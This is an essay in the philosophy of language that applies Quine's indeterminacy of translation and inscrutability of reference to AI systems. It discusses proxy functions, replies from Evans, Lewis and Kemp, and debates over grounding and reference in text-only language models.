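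To ask whether the gavagai at the ear is the same as the gavagai at the foot, the linguist has to know which foreign expression means "is the same as". Suppose he thinks it is "plim", asks the question using that word, and the speaker says yes. If "plim" does mean "is the same as", gavagais are rabbits. But if it means "belongs to the same animal as", gavagais could be rabbit parts. Quine makes this point on page 72 with rabbit stages and the translation "are stages of the same animal".

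Quine calls a guess like the one about "plim" an *analytical hypothesis*. The linguist divides what he hears into short recurring segments, treats these as words, and equates them with English words or constructions so that his translations fit the yeses and noes he has collected. He needs such guesses to get beyond a list of simple sentences. Once he has made a few, he can ask the speaker about almost anything. He may then forget that he understands the answers only if those early guesses were right.

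He could test "plim" further by asking about people, trees and stones. Quine thinks someone who wanted to keep the rabbit-part translation could always do so by adjusting the translation of other words. He says this could "doubtless" be done, but he doesn't do it.

Quine offers a further test for comparing two words within English (pp. 54–55). Two words count as synonymous for a speaker if the speaker would agree that "All Fs are Gs and vice versa", whatever stimulation came first. English speakers reject "All rabbits are rabbit parts", so "rabbit" and "rabbit part" differ in meaning for them. The test works only if "all" and "are" already have a settled translation. English speakers assume that other English speakers mean the same things by their words as they do. Anyone who talks to a chatbot in English makes the same assumption about a much less familiar speaker.

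### A shuffle of three animals

Quine later gave a more general argument that doesn't depend on odd objects like rabbit stages. A *proxy function* assigns every object a proxy, with different proxies for different objects. We can then reinterpret the whole language so that each word applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to.

The simplest proxy function is a permutation, which shuffles the objects among themselves. Suppose the world contains only Flora, a white rabbit; Gus, a brown goat; and Dot, a white dog, who is chasing Flora. The permutation π sends Flora to Gus, Gus to Dot, and Dot to Flora. Applying π to every name and predicate gives the right-hand column below.

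| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Flora" | Flora | Gus |
| "Gus" | Gus | Dot |
| "Dot" | Dot | Flora |
| "is a rabbit" | Flora | Gus |
| "is white" | Flora, Dot | Gus, Flora |
| "chases" | Dot, then Flora | Flora, then Gus |

"Flora is a rabbit" is true on the ordinary interpretation. On the new one, "Flora" refers to Gus and "is a rabbit" is true of Gus, so the sentence is still true. "Gus is white" was false and is still false, because "Gus" now refers to Dot and "is white" is true only of Gus and Flora. "Dot chases Flora" is true on both interpretations, and "Flora chases Dot" is false on both. General sentences keep their truth values too. "Every rabbit is white" is still true, because "is a rabbit" now applies only to Gus, and "is white" also applies to him.

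This works for any number of objects. If a name refers to x and a predicate has the extension E, the new interpretation changes x to π(x) and E to the set of proxies of everything in E. Since no two objects share a proxy,

π(x) is in π(E) if and only if x is in E.

Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and", "all" and "some". The phrase "is the same as" can keep its original interpretation.

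The new interpretation fits what people already say. A person who sees Flora and says "That's a rabbit" is right on both interpretations, provided that "that" shifts along with the other words. Yet it seems absurd that the word should have anything to do with Gus, who may be in another field. A natural objection is that a word refers to whatever normally causes people to use it, and it is rabbits that cause people to say "rabbit".

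This objection may well exclude Gus. It is weaker against some of Quine's proxies, such as the region of space and time an object occupies, since the causes of people's talk about Flora all lie in Flora's region. The objection also relies on a theory of reference to settle what "rabbit" refers to, so Quine is right that the record of yeses and noes is not enough by itself. This is the *inscrutability of reference*, the thesis that a speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour do not fix which objects a word refers to.

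### From words to whole sentences

A proxy function leaves the truth value of every sentence unchanged, so it can't show that two people might translate a whole sentence in conflicting ways. Quine makes that stronger claim separately, as the *indeterminacy of translation*. He holds that two translation manuals could each fit everything every speaker is disposed to say and still translate many sentences incompatibly. One manual might even translate a sentence into a true English sentence and the other into a false one, as long as no stimulation would prompt speakers to agree to either (pp. 73–74).

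*On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) divides the thesis into two claims. The first is that conflicting translations can fit all the observable data, and the second is that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right. One could accept the first claim and reject the second by holding that the speaker means one definite thing that no observer could ever discover.

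Quine admits on page 72 that he has no actual pair of rival manuals. Producing a second manual for a known language would mean redoing all the work of translation without the usual help. He expects the conflicts to arise in sentences far from observation. For example, a translator who had to put "Neutrinos lack mass" into the language of people without modern physics would have to coin words or stretch old ones, and Quine sees no neutral meaning against which to check the translation. That is plausible, but it is not an example of two manuals that both work. The case for the inscrutability of reference is much stronger, because anyone can check a permutation.

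### What behaviour does settle

Quine lists on page 68 what the linguist can establish from yeses and noes alone, starting with the translation of observation sentences. The linguist may be wrong about "Gavagai" as a whole sentence, but only in the way that anyone generalising from a sample may be.

Behaviour can also reveal differences in how people sort things. Quine mentions islanders who are said to speak of pelicans as their half-brothers (p. 77). They have a short sentence to which they say yes when they see either a half-brother or a pelican, and English has no short equivalent. The linguist can discover this without analytical hypotheses. He could discover in the same way that a machine groups together things that people keep apart.

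The second item on Quine's list is a group of logical words, for which he gives tests on pages 57 and 58:

- An expression is *negation* if adding it to a short sentence that a speaker says yes to produces one that the speaker says no to, and the other way round.
- An expression is *conjunction* ("and") if speakers say yes to the compound when, and only when, they are prepared to say yes to each part.
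- An expression is *alternation* ("or") if speakers say no to the compound when, and only when, they are prepared to say no to each part.

Quine limits the tests to short sentences because people get confused by long ones. The test for "or" uses "no" answers because people can say yes to the whole sentence without being prepared to say yes to either half, as with "It is heads or it is tails" when the coin is under a cup.

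The tests leave something open, because verdicts on the parts of a sentence don't always determine the verdict on the whole. A speaker who can't see the same coin has no verdict on "It is heads", "It is tails" or "It is scratched". The speaker will still say no to "It is heads and it is tails", but will have no verdict on "It is heads and it is scratched". This gap is small compared with the one for "all" and "some". Whether all rabbits are timid depends on what "rabbit" is true of, which stimulus meaning doesn't fix.

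Under the tests, a linguist could never discover a people who sincerely accept sentences of the form "p and not p". If speakers readily said yes to a sentence he translated that way, that would be evidence he had mistranslated "and" or "not". Quine compares this to how we treat an English speaker who answers "Yes and no". We assume the speaker understands the question in two senses, not that he is contradicting himself.

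Dolan (1967), in *A Note on Quine's Theory of Radical Translation*, finds these tests reasonable but doubts that they are purely behavioural. The test for negation applies to any sentence of the language, so the linguist must already know which strings of sounds are sentences. Quine gives no behavioural test for that, and Dolan thinks one is very unlikely to exist. Even if people react with surprise to "This stone is an hour", that doesn't show it isn't a proper sentence, because plenty of proper sentences surprise them too.

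### Has Quine left out some of the evidence?

Dolan was writing in a journal of machine translation, a field where nobody could say clearly what a correct translation was. His main argument starts from Quine's claim that a linguist who becomes bilingual can translate all occasion sentences, including ones like "Bachelor" that depend on private knowledge. The linguist checks whether the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning for him. Dolan points out that the match has to hold for all bilinguals, not just one. If a bilingual man caught a rabbit when he was twelve, "Gavagai" and "There's an animal of the kind I caught when I was twelve" may have the same stimulus meaning for him, even though neither translates the other.

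Quine's method assumes that every foreign occasion sentence has an English counterpart that matches it for every bilingual. Dolan asks what could explain such agreement. A person can become bilingual without other bilinguals to copy, and the tests available to a linguist who isn't bilingual don't determine how to translate a sentence like "Bachelor". Inborn ways of organising experience might explain the agreement, but Dolan thinks this implausible. He adds that anything strong enough to explain it would probably rule out the conflicting translations as well. He concludes that language learners use evidence that Quine's tests ignore. If so, Quine has shown only that some of the evidence, taken alone, doesn't settle translation.

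The conclusion is fair within its limits, but it weakens Quine's account less than it seems to. Quine acknowledges that his list doesn't cover all the evidence, and he can explain much of the agreement. Each community corrects people who say yes to "Bachelor" at the wrong faces, so people trained in both languages will tend to say yes to both sentences at the same faces. The agreement also concerns whole sentences, so two bilinguals could match "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" perfectly without settling whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or rabbit parts. Dolan doesn't identify the missing evidence, so it's hard to say whether a machine would detect it.

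In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, the linguist Noam Chomsky objects to Quine's picture of learning. He describes it as a narrowly Humean theory, after the philosopher David Hume, in which knowing a language amounts to having sentences linked by association to each other and to stimuli. Quine's learner does start with an inborn sense of which stimulations resemble each other, which Chomsky calls "an innate quality space with a built-in distance measure". He thought that children bring far more than this to language. If he is right, human biology may lead every child to take "rabbit" as a word for rabbits, so that the linguists' preference for whole objects is close to being a law about people after all. But this reply depends entirely on what humans are born with, so it gives no reason to expect the same preference in a neural network with a different structure and different training.

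Chomsky also argued that translation is not special, because theories in every science go beyond the evidence and nobody concludes that physics has no facts. An article in the Dutch journal *De Nieuwe Taalgids* objects that his argument treats a theory of meaning as a form of scepticism. Quine had anticipated the comparison with physics (pp. 75–76). A physicist always works within some theory, and can call a sentence true or false according to that theory. But people wonder what a foreigner meant without having any particular translation manual in mind, and two manuals that fit all the behaviour may give opposite answers. Chomsky and Quine disagree about whether anything besides behaviour could make one manual right. Chomsky would look to the speaker's mind or brain, while Quine replies that another bilingual's nerves might embody a different manual. Chomsky's second argument doesn't rely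 on similarities between humans, so if it succeeds, it applies to machines as much as to people.

### White feet and natural properties

The philosopher Gareth Evans, in *Identity and Predication* (1975), looked for the answer in how words combine. Speakers understand sentences they have never heard before, such as one Dolan had given about a large, wary, young, quick, white rabbit with green leaves in its mouth. Evans argued that an account of what words refer to should help explain this ability, which a translation manual doesn't have to do.

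Suppose a speaker sees a brown rabbit with one white foot and says yes to "Gavagai?" and "White foot?" but no to "White gavagai?". We would expect these answers if gavagais are rabbits. But if gavagais are undetached rabbit parts, the white foot is a white gavagai, and the speaker should have said yes to "White gavagai?" too. A defender of the rabbit-part translation could say that "white" means "part of a white animal" when it comes before "gavagai". But it can't mean that before "foot", because the rabbit is brown, so this translation needs two meanings for "white" while the rabbit translation needs only one.

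On page 69, Quine allows a manual to translate a word one way in some contexts and another way in others. He thinks the extra complexity makes the manual inconvenient, but Evans takes it as evidence that the manual misdescribes what the speaker has learned. Evans's view is better, at least if the aim is to predict what the speaker will say about new combinations. However, his argument doesn't work against proxy functions, which reinterpret "white", "foot" and "gavagai" together, so every combination comes out right without giving any word a second meaning.

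Evans's reply also applies to machines better than most replies do. An investigator can show a system the brown rabbit with the white foot and ask all three questions without assuming that its similarity judgments match people's. But the investigator must assume that the system uses "white" the same way in every combination. If it had learned "white gavagai" as a separate phrase, its answers would provide little evidence about "gavagai" alone.

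David Lewis proposed a different kind of constraint in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He thought that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really are alike. When several interpretations fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, he held that the correct one assigns the most natural properties to the speaker's words. This constraint excludes the shuffle of Flora, Gus and Dot in any world of realistic size, because "is a rabbit" would then apply to things that have nothing in common except their place in the shuffle. It less clearly excludes rabbit stages, because Lewis believed that lasting things consist of stages, and the stages of rabbits resemble each other about as closely as rabbits do.

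Lewis meant naturalness to belong to the world rather than to human psychology, so his constraint should apply to a machine's words too. Investigators would still have to judge which properties are natural, using only science and their own sense of similarity. Naturalness also would not turn a bad fit into a good one. The snow classifier, for example, was responding to snow, which is a fairly natural property.

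### How children learn words from a few examples

A toddler who hears "cow" once or twice can often point out another cow. Suppose the child sees a million bits of information, about as much as a small black-and-white picture contains. There are 2^1,000,000 such pictures, and a word could in principle apply to any selection of them. A learner who considered every selection equally likely would learn nothing about one picture from being told about another, and so would need to be told whether the word applies to each of the 2^1,000,000. Children must therefore expect words to have certain kinds of meaning. They may be able to consider only a small range of meanings, or they may consider a huge range but find a few much more likely than the rest.

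Counting the ways to sort pictures gives a good argument that people share strong expectations about words, and that communication depends on them. But it doesn't answer Quine, because "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" sort the pictures in the same way. Experiments with children have a similar limit. Asking a child about an ear lying by itself can show whether the child takes a new word to apply to a whole animal or just to its ear, but no such test separates an animal from its undetached parts. *Indeterminacy of Translation and Innate Concepts* reports that many cognitive scientists think evidence of inborn constraints has overcome Quine's argument. The review finds good evidence that children have concepts before they have language, but weaker evidence that the concepts are inborn.

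Psychologists often attribute to Quine the claim that nobody could learn a word that has infinitely many possible meanings. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, point out that he never said this, and prove the claim false under fairly weak conditions. In their model, a learner hears a word many times, considers some possible meanings each time, and keeps only those considered every time. The learner always considers the right meaning, but has some chance of not considering each wrong one, and has learned the word once every wrong meaning has been eliminated.

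If there are infinitely many wrong meanings, it isn't enough for each of them to drop out eventually, because there might always be more left. Blythe and his co-authors show that the learner succeeds if some meanings are slightly more plausible than others. They rank the wrong meanings and let the m-th one occur with probability

c / m^γ

where c, which is less than 1, is the probability for the most plausible wrong meaning, and γ controls how quickly the others become less plausible. In their simulations, c is 0.99 and γ is only 0.01, so the ranking is almost flat. With about 17 million possible meanings, roughly 14 million would occur to the learner each time. The learner still succeeds, and the time needed hardly depends on how many meanings there are. By the time the most plausible wrong meaning has gone, the others have usually gone too. On the paper's approximation, 999 learners in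 1,000 would know the word after about 690 hearings.

A learner who counts how often each meaning occurs can succeed even when the right one occurs on fewer than half the occasions, as long as it occurs more often than any other in the long run. If plausibility falls off only logarithmically down the ranking, learning may take forever, but in the case that the paper works out, this would matter only with more than about 10^18 possible meanings.

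Blythe and colleagues accept Quine's point that a learner can't eliminate a meaning that always accompanies the right one. They think people escape this problem because some meanings are more plausible than others, and they suggest that odd meanings drop out along with ordinary ones. "Undetached rabbit part" would occur to a learner only when "rabbit" did too, so a learner who ruled out "rabbit" would have ruled out both. This works when the word means "grass" and a rabbit happens to be nearby. When the word does mean "rabbit", the learner never rules out "rabbit", and nothing in the world rules out the odd meaning, so the learner can drop it only if it sometimes fails to come to mind.

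How strongly a machine ranks one possible meaning above the others matters less than whether it ranks first the meaning a person would. The snow classifier favoured snow, whereas a person given the same training photographs would probably have favoured the animal. Until someone supplies photographs that separate the two, what the word means to a learner depends on how it ranks their plausibility, and a machine's ranking may differ from ours.

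### Does indeterminacy matter in practice?

None of these replies has ended the argument. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, judged that most writing on the thesis rested on misunderstandings and that there was no good argument for or against it. It may help to treat indeterminacy as a matter of degree, which depends on how many interpretations fit a speaker and how much they differ. Each reply would then count for something if it ruled out some interpretations, even if others remained. Fewer would probably remain for a person than for a machine, because shared human biology rules out some interpretations only for people.

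One could also accept the thesis but deny that it matters in practice for AI alignment. On this view, it is like scepticism about other minds. Nobody can refute the idea that other people have no inner life, but it doesn't change how we treat them. Similarly, the thesis would show only that we can't be completely certain what an AI system means, which we already knew.

A match in stimulus meaning leaves undecided what a word refers to, but this inscrutability of reference seems to make no practical difference. Suppose someone tells a robot not to hurt any rabbits, and its word "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts. Its other words are adjusted to match, so it has the same dispositions to verbal behaviour as a robot whose word applies to rabbits. If it also acts on its words in the same way, the rabbits are equally safe with either robot.

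The practical danger is that a system's dispositions differ from people's and nobody has noticed. An investigator can test only a sample of scenes, and a system that agrees with people on all of them may disagree on the next one, as the snow classifier did. This is ordinary uncertainty that more testing can reduce, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it along with the question of rabbit stages.

Indeterminacy in translating whole sentences, if it is real, is harder to dismiss. Two translation manuals might fit everything a system is disposed to say and still translate one of its sentences into English sentences that contradict each other. Users might then act differently depending on which manual they chose, even though the system would behave the same way.

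## What counts as the same stimulus for a person and a machine?

More testing helps only if the person and the machine are responding to the same thing, and it isn't obvious what that requires. Suppose a person and a robot with a camera look at the same rabbit, and an investigator asks each of them "Rabbit?". The *distal stimulus*, the object in the world that causes the answers, is the same for both. The *proximal stimulus*, the input at the senses or sensors, is different, because the light triggers cells in the person's retinas and pixels on the robot's chip. Quine defined stimulus meaning by the proximal stimulus. This caused him trouble even in comparing two people, because their senses don't match either.

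### Two people with no receptors in common

*Word and Object* treats a visual stimulation as a pattern of light at the eye. Quine (1992) later defined a stimulation, in *Pursuit of Truth*, as the set of all the outward-facing sensory receptors that fire on an occasion, in the order in which they fire. The set includes receptors that have nothing to do with the speaker's answer. If he says yes to "Rabbit?" while wearing tight shoes, the pressure receptors firing in his feet are part of the stimulation.

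On this definition, a linguist and a speaker can never have the same stimulation, because they share no receptors. Their stimulations could still be similar, with corresponding receptors firing in each, but only if people's nerve endings are laid out in much the same way. Quine came to think that we shouldn't expect such similar layouts, and that they shouldn't matter, because people can agree that there is a rabbit on the lawn without comparing their retinas.

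In 1981 Quine tried to avoid the problem by defining observation sentences for one speaker at a time. A sentence was observational for a speaker who would give the same verdict whenever the same receptors fired again, and observational for a community if it was observational for every member. The philosopher Lars Bergström objected in 1988 that a sentence could pass this test even if the members disagreed with one another about it. Quine realised that he had given an example himself in a 1974 lecture. Two people fishing from the same bank can each answer reliably to "I just felt a nibble", but one will say yes when the other says no. He therefore added that speakers must also agree when they witness the same occasion. To judge what counts as witnessing it, we imagine ourselves in the other person's position (p. 43).

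That last step is difficult with a machine. People are good at imagining how a rabbit looks from where somebody else is standing, but much worse at imagining what reaches a system that shrinks every picture before processing it, or one that detects infrared.

Comparing two sentences for a single speaker, as with "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man", avoids the need to match a person's receptors with a machine's pixels. As Quine notes on page 44, this comparison still makes sense when everyone's stimulations are private. An investigator could therefore test whether a machine gives the same verdicts on "Wolf" and "Snow", and separately whether people do. If the verdicts match only for the machine, something is wrong. But this check would miss a machine that called wolves "huskies" and huskies "wolves", because its verdicts on the two words would differ as much as people's do.

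### Davidson's shared rabbit

The philosopher Donald Davidson suggested a simpler remedy at a small conference at Stanford in 1986. He would place the stimulus at the nearest shared cause of the two speakers' behaviour, which will often be the rabbit. Kemp (2022), in *Observation Sentences Revisited*, describes this picture as a triangle, with the translator, the speaker and an external object or event at its corners. Davidson set it out in "Meaning, Truth and Evidence" (1990).

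Treating the object itself as the stimulus works well for a robot that gives the right answers. The robot's sensor could be a camera or a sonar, because nothing between the rabbit and the answer has to match what happens in a person. People usually talk about machine vision this way too, counting a photograph as "a wolf" because there is a wolf in it.

Treating the shared scene as the stimulus works less well when the person and the machine answer differently. Shown a husky in the snow and asked "Wolf?", a person says no because of the dog, while a classifier that relies on snow says yes. An investigator who records the stimulus as "husky" has already divided up the scene as people do, so the record will show that the machine made a mistake, but not that it was responding consistently to the snow.

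Quine concedes that he could have put the stimulus where Davidson does, since he is happy to talk about rabbits as well as nerve endings, but he had two reasons not to. Some observation sentences, such as "It's dark", have no obvious object, so Davidson would need to say that speakers share a situation, and Quine found situations too vague. He also wanted to explain how people get from the firing of their own receptors to talk about a world they have in common. Kemp agrees that starting from the shared rabbit assumes they have already taken that step. This objection is serious for machines, because the snow classifier didn't take it, though it may seem fussy for people, who nearly always do.

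### Why people agree, and why a machine might not

By the time of *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine had given up on shared stimulation. Each speaker has private stimulus meanings, and a translation is good if conversation goes smoothly when people use it. On page 44, Quine describes people as "dissimilar machines similarly programmed". Other speakers correct what we say, but our nervous systems can produce it in different ways.

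A rabbit appears and the speaker says "Gavagai". Later another rabbit appears, the linguist tries "Gavagai", and the speaker agrees. The two rabbits were alike by both the speaker's and the linguist's standards of similarity. If the speaker's and the linguist's receptors don't correspond, we still have to explain why their standards agree.

Quine answered this in "Progress on Two Fronts" (1996), which Kemp quotes at length. He calls the agreement a *pre-established harmony*, after Leibniz's idea that God arranged for things to keep in step without acting on one another. Quine replaces God with natural selection. Animals expect similar stimulations to be followed by similar things. If an animal's sense of similarity fits the regularities around it, more of these expectations come true, which helps it catch prey and avoid being caught. Selection therefore brings each creature's standards of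 similarity into line with the environment. Because people inherit their standards from the same ancestors, those standards also agree from person to person.

A machine doesn't inherit a standard of similarity from ancestors, as a person does. Training does something comparable by adjusting a network until its responses fit a set of examples, which people usually choose. But the responses need to fit only those examples. The snow classifier's standard of similarity suited its 20 photographs perfectly. A person's standard also has limits, since it suits the world that human ancestors lived in, but other people's standards tend to fail in the same cases, so the failures rarely cause disagreement.

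If Quine is right, a linguist who has seen two or three rabbits can reasonably rely on the harmony. An investigator testing a machine can't, because part of the test's purpose is to find out whether such a harmony exists.

### Recording what reaches the body

Kemp wants a stimulus that is close to the body, as Quine's was, but that different people can share. He proposes to record what arrives at the senses instead of how the senses respond. If a person's body were removed from a scene, it would leave a hollow. The light, sound, heat and airborne chemicals in a layer about a centimetre thick around that hollow make up what he calls a *stimulus field*. Each entry in the record gives the question, a place on the body, what is present there, and the verdict.

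| Question | Place | What is present | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rotten eggs?" | the nose | hydrogen sulphide | yes |
| "Barking?" | left ear | a pure tone at 440 Hz and 80 decibels | no |
| "Rabbit?" | midway between the eyes | a pattern of light, stored as a video file | yes |
| "Warm?" | left cheek | a temperature of 32 °C | yes |

Kemp imagines recording the light with a pinhole camera between the person's eyes that covers 180 degrees horizontally and 120 degrees vertically. The investigator collects entries like these for many people and keeps those that hold for nearly everyone, say 95%. These entries make up the sentence's stimulus field for the whole community. The field is described without reference to receptors, so it doesn't matter that people's receptors differ.

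Kemp presents this as a thought experiment about people, but he says it could apply to any sensory detector. It hardly needs adapting for a system that accepts video, because an investigator can give the system the file and play the same file to a person through a headset. The two then receive the same stimulus in a fairly literal sense, as long as the system doesn't discard much of the detail first.

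An investigator would have more to do with a machine that has unfamiliar sensors. Kemp considers aliens who sense magnetic fields. A translator would have to find out which changes in the field go with the aliens' "yes" answers, and then what in the surroundings causes those changes. If the aliens had none of our senses, we and they would have no shared observations for checking each other. A machine with only sonar would be in this position for "Red", though not for "Wall".

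Another weakness of Kemp's camera is that it doesn't record what the person is attending to. If someone is watching a small event in the distance while a neighbour holds up a large protest sign, the recording will mostly show the sign. Kemp expects repeated trials to expose the sign as noise. They will if the sign is there on some occasions and not on others, but not if it is always there, as the snow was behind every wolf.

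He also doesn't limit his descriptions entirely to the surface of the body. A person can tell that something is solid only by grasping it or being struck by it, so his entry for "Solid" records that the person seizes a baseball, which is the kind of distal object his method was supposed to avoid.

Even so, stimulus fields seem the best of these proposals for comparing a person with a machine. They let the investigator hold the input fixed and see whether the verdicts differ, without first deciding whether the picture counts as a wolf or as snow. The investigator can ask Davidson's question about which object caused each answer afterwards. Kemp also says that his method secures agreement between people without appealing to pre-established harmony. Recording the agreement requires no such appeal, but something must still explain why 95% of people give the same verdict. Kemp accepts that harmony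 explains it and leaves the matter to the study of evolution. No such explanation covers a machine, so investigators have to check whether the machine agrees with people.

### Carnap's robot without its eyes

A text-only model presents a different problem because no rabbit ever affects its input directly. It is like Carnap's robot without organ A, the organ it used to see objects. An investigator can only give it descriptions, as Carnap's investigator did through organ B. If he describes an animal like a horse with one horn and asks whether it is a unicorn, the model will probably say yes. But he has never connected "horse" or "horn" to anything he has shown the model. The answer is therefore evidence of how the model relates the three words to each other, but it doesn't establish what any of them applies to.

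A text-only model does receive stimulation. The text of a question is a proximal stimulus, and a person can read the same text. But the model never receives stimulation from a rabbit except through somebody's words. When Quine's bystander points at a half-hidden animal and says "Gavagai", a listener has two pieces of evidence, the glimpse and the word. The model has only words, though from an enormous number of people.

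In Quine's terms, the training text resembles collateral information. Such information influences what a person says about a poor glimpse, as when the rabbit-fly makes a local speaker more likely to say yes. The model has a great deal of this information but no glimpses to apply it to.

In *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, King (2024) cites estimates that a child hears about 10 million words a year and that a language model trains on about 300 billion words or pieces of words. At that rate, a child would need 30,000 years to hear as much. King, who defends Quine's kind of empiricism, also stresses that human language is grounded in the senses and that a language model's output isn't. He concludes from these two differences that the way models learn is no guide to the way people do. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether so much second-hand evidence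 can give a model's words a meaning.

Well before language models existed, Hilary Putnam in 1981 and Davidson in 1990 both argued that a machine that only exchanged text could not use human language meaningfully, because it would not have sufficiently direct contact with the things people mostly talk about. They were considering the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The argument fits Davidson's triangle of two speakers and a shared object, since a machine limited to text never encounters the object, such as a rabbit.

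### The octopus and the coconut

The best-known version of this worry is a story by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

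They also thought the octopus would eventually give itself away. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus couldn't answer, because it had never perceived the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so a superintelligent octopus should have no trouble. In their version, the castaways might never notice the change. The prediction about performance therefore now looks wrong, but the claim about meaning doesn't depend on it.

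*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) describes a harder test for the octopus, in which it suddenly has to work out which of the objects around it is a coconut. Its skill with the word would be useless. This is close to Quine's test. If someone held up a coconut and asked "Coconut?", the octopus could neither assent nor dissent, so the sight of a coconut would belong to neither half of the word's stimulus meaning. The octopus may know from the messages that coconuts are brown and hairy, but it learned "brown" and "hairy" in the same way, so it can't recognise those either.

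The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had compared this predicament in 1990 to learning Chinese from a dictionary entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more Chinese. He called it the *symbol grounding problem*. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. The numbers for a word aren't arbitrary, because training places words that occur in similar contexts close together. But a system that relates numbers only to other numbers seems as cut off from coconuts as one that relates symbols to symbols, so they speak of a *vector grounding problem*.

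The octopus may be closer to recognising coconuts than the story suggests. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments in which models trained on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, and a few examples were enough to line up a model's structure with the real one. An octopus that had learned how hundreds of objects relate to each other might likewise need someone to name only a few of them. This would show that it was well prepared to learn what "coconut" applies to, but not whether its word already meant anything before the first example.

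### Can relations between words be enough?

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume, without argument, that meaning depends on reference. Many words and phrases that we understand have no clear referent. "Justice" doesn't pick out an object, nothing could be a perpetual motion machine, and people can understand "aphid-sized accordion" the first time they hear it.

Even for ordinary objects, they argue, reference isn't what matters most. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of printed paper, but a country could make its stamps out of glass or make them too small to see, and intelligent ants might use chemical signals. Roughly, something is a stamp if one pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, which philosophers call *conceptual role* theory, a word's meaning comes from how its concept relates to others, such as payment,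 letters and delivery. Similarly, the physics equation f = m · a relates force, mass and acceleration without defining each one separately, and people can understand it without knowing what mass ultimately is.

Text carries a lot of information about such connections because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the connections from text to inferring a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role that matters more for some words than for others.

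The examples, like Carnap's earlier "unicorn" and "goblin", are good evidence that there is more to meaning than reference. But Carnap's linguist could tell those two words apart only because he had connected other words, such as "horse" and "horn", with things. "Aphid-sized accordion" makes sense to people who have come across aphids or accordions, or at least things like them. Any particular word can have meaning without a referent, but it doesn't follow that all words can at once.

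Conceptual role also can't fix what words refer to, because the shuffle of Flora, Gus and Dot left every inference between sentences unchanged. Millière and Buckner (2026) list further difficulties in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of these debates. If the whole network of connections determines what a word means, any change to the network threatens to change every meaning. It is also unclear whether a statistical link between words is an inference, since an inference can be correct or incorrect. Finally, the philosopher Ned Block formulated the theory for a system that connects sensory input with behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense.

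### Borrowing reference from other speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) offer a different defence of language models. They accept that reference matters but argue that it is easy to achieve. They adapt an example of Putnam's, in which ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The trail isn't about anybody, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

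Luke's only source is a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. He has never met Peano, and the one substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel. His knowledge and experience therefore can't explain why his word refers to Peano. Externalists such as Putnam and Saul Kripke explain it by the word's history, which runs from Luke through other speakers back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell elms from beeches still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because they use the word for whatever experts call beeches.

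Suppose a language model trains on the article Luke read and produces the same sentence. The name "Peano" then comes to it through the same chain of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that if Luke needs no experience of Peano to refer to him, the model's lack of experience can't count against it either. They don't claim to have proved that the model's words refer, because they leave open whether it belongs to the speech community in the right way.

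The main doubt is that a model may be incapable of intending anything, whereas Luke presumably intends, without thinking about it, to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against demanding more of models than of small children, who refer to things successfully without any clear idea of what a speech community is. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to hold ordinary conversations, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. The case is persuasive, but someone who doubts that models have intentions can reply that Izzy, unlike a model, has a human brain and wants to get out of the chamber.

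Millière and Buckner describe several ways of answering the doubt. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of an intention, because developers build it to continue past usage. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement for an intention and holds that mechanical repetition is enough to pass a name along. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to libraries, whose books get their meaning from the people who wrote them. They also identify a case that is hard for any view of this kind. A model can draw something using typed characters and make up a name for one of its parts. No earlier speaker has used the name for that part, so there is no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald suggest crediting the model with intentions if that best explains what it does. Pepp suggests a simpler ability to have an object in mind.

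If the externalists are right, a text-only model's word "rabbit" would refer to rabbits, even though no rabbit could ever prompt the model to say yes to "Rabbit?" The model would be like a person who can't tell elms from beeches, except that its limitation covers nearly every word for how things look, sound or feel. That person can get by because other people can tell the trees apart, and a model can rely on people in the same way while it is talking to them. But having the right reference wouldn't help it decide for itself whether there was a rabbit under a mower.

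### Does it matter what the system is for?

Mandelkern and Linzen report that Patrick Butlin (2021) thinks externalism works for chatbots but not for language models as such. His reason, which Millière and Buckner find plausible at first sight, is that the two have different functions. A system whose function is to predict the next word succeeds if it keeps track of what people write. But a chatbot that advises walkers on which berries are safe to eat fails if somebody is poisoned, however natural its answer sounded, so keeping track of berries helps it succeed.

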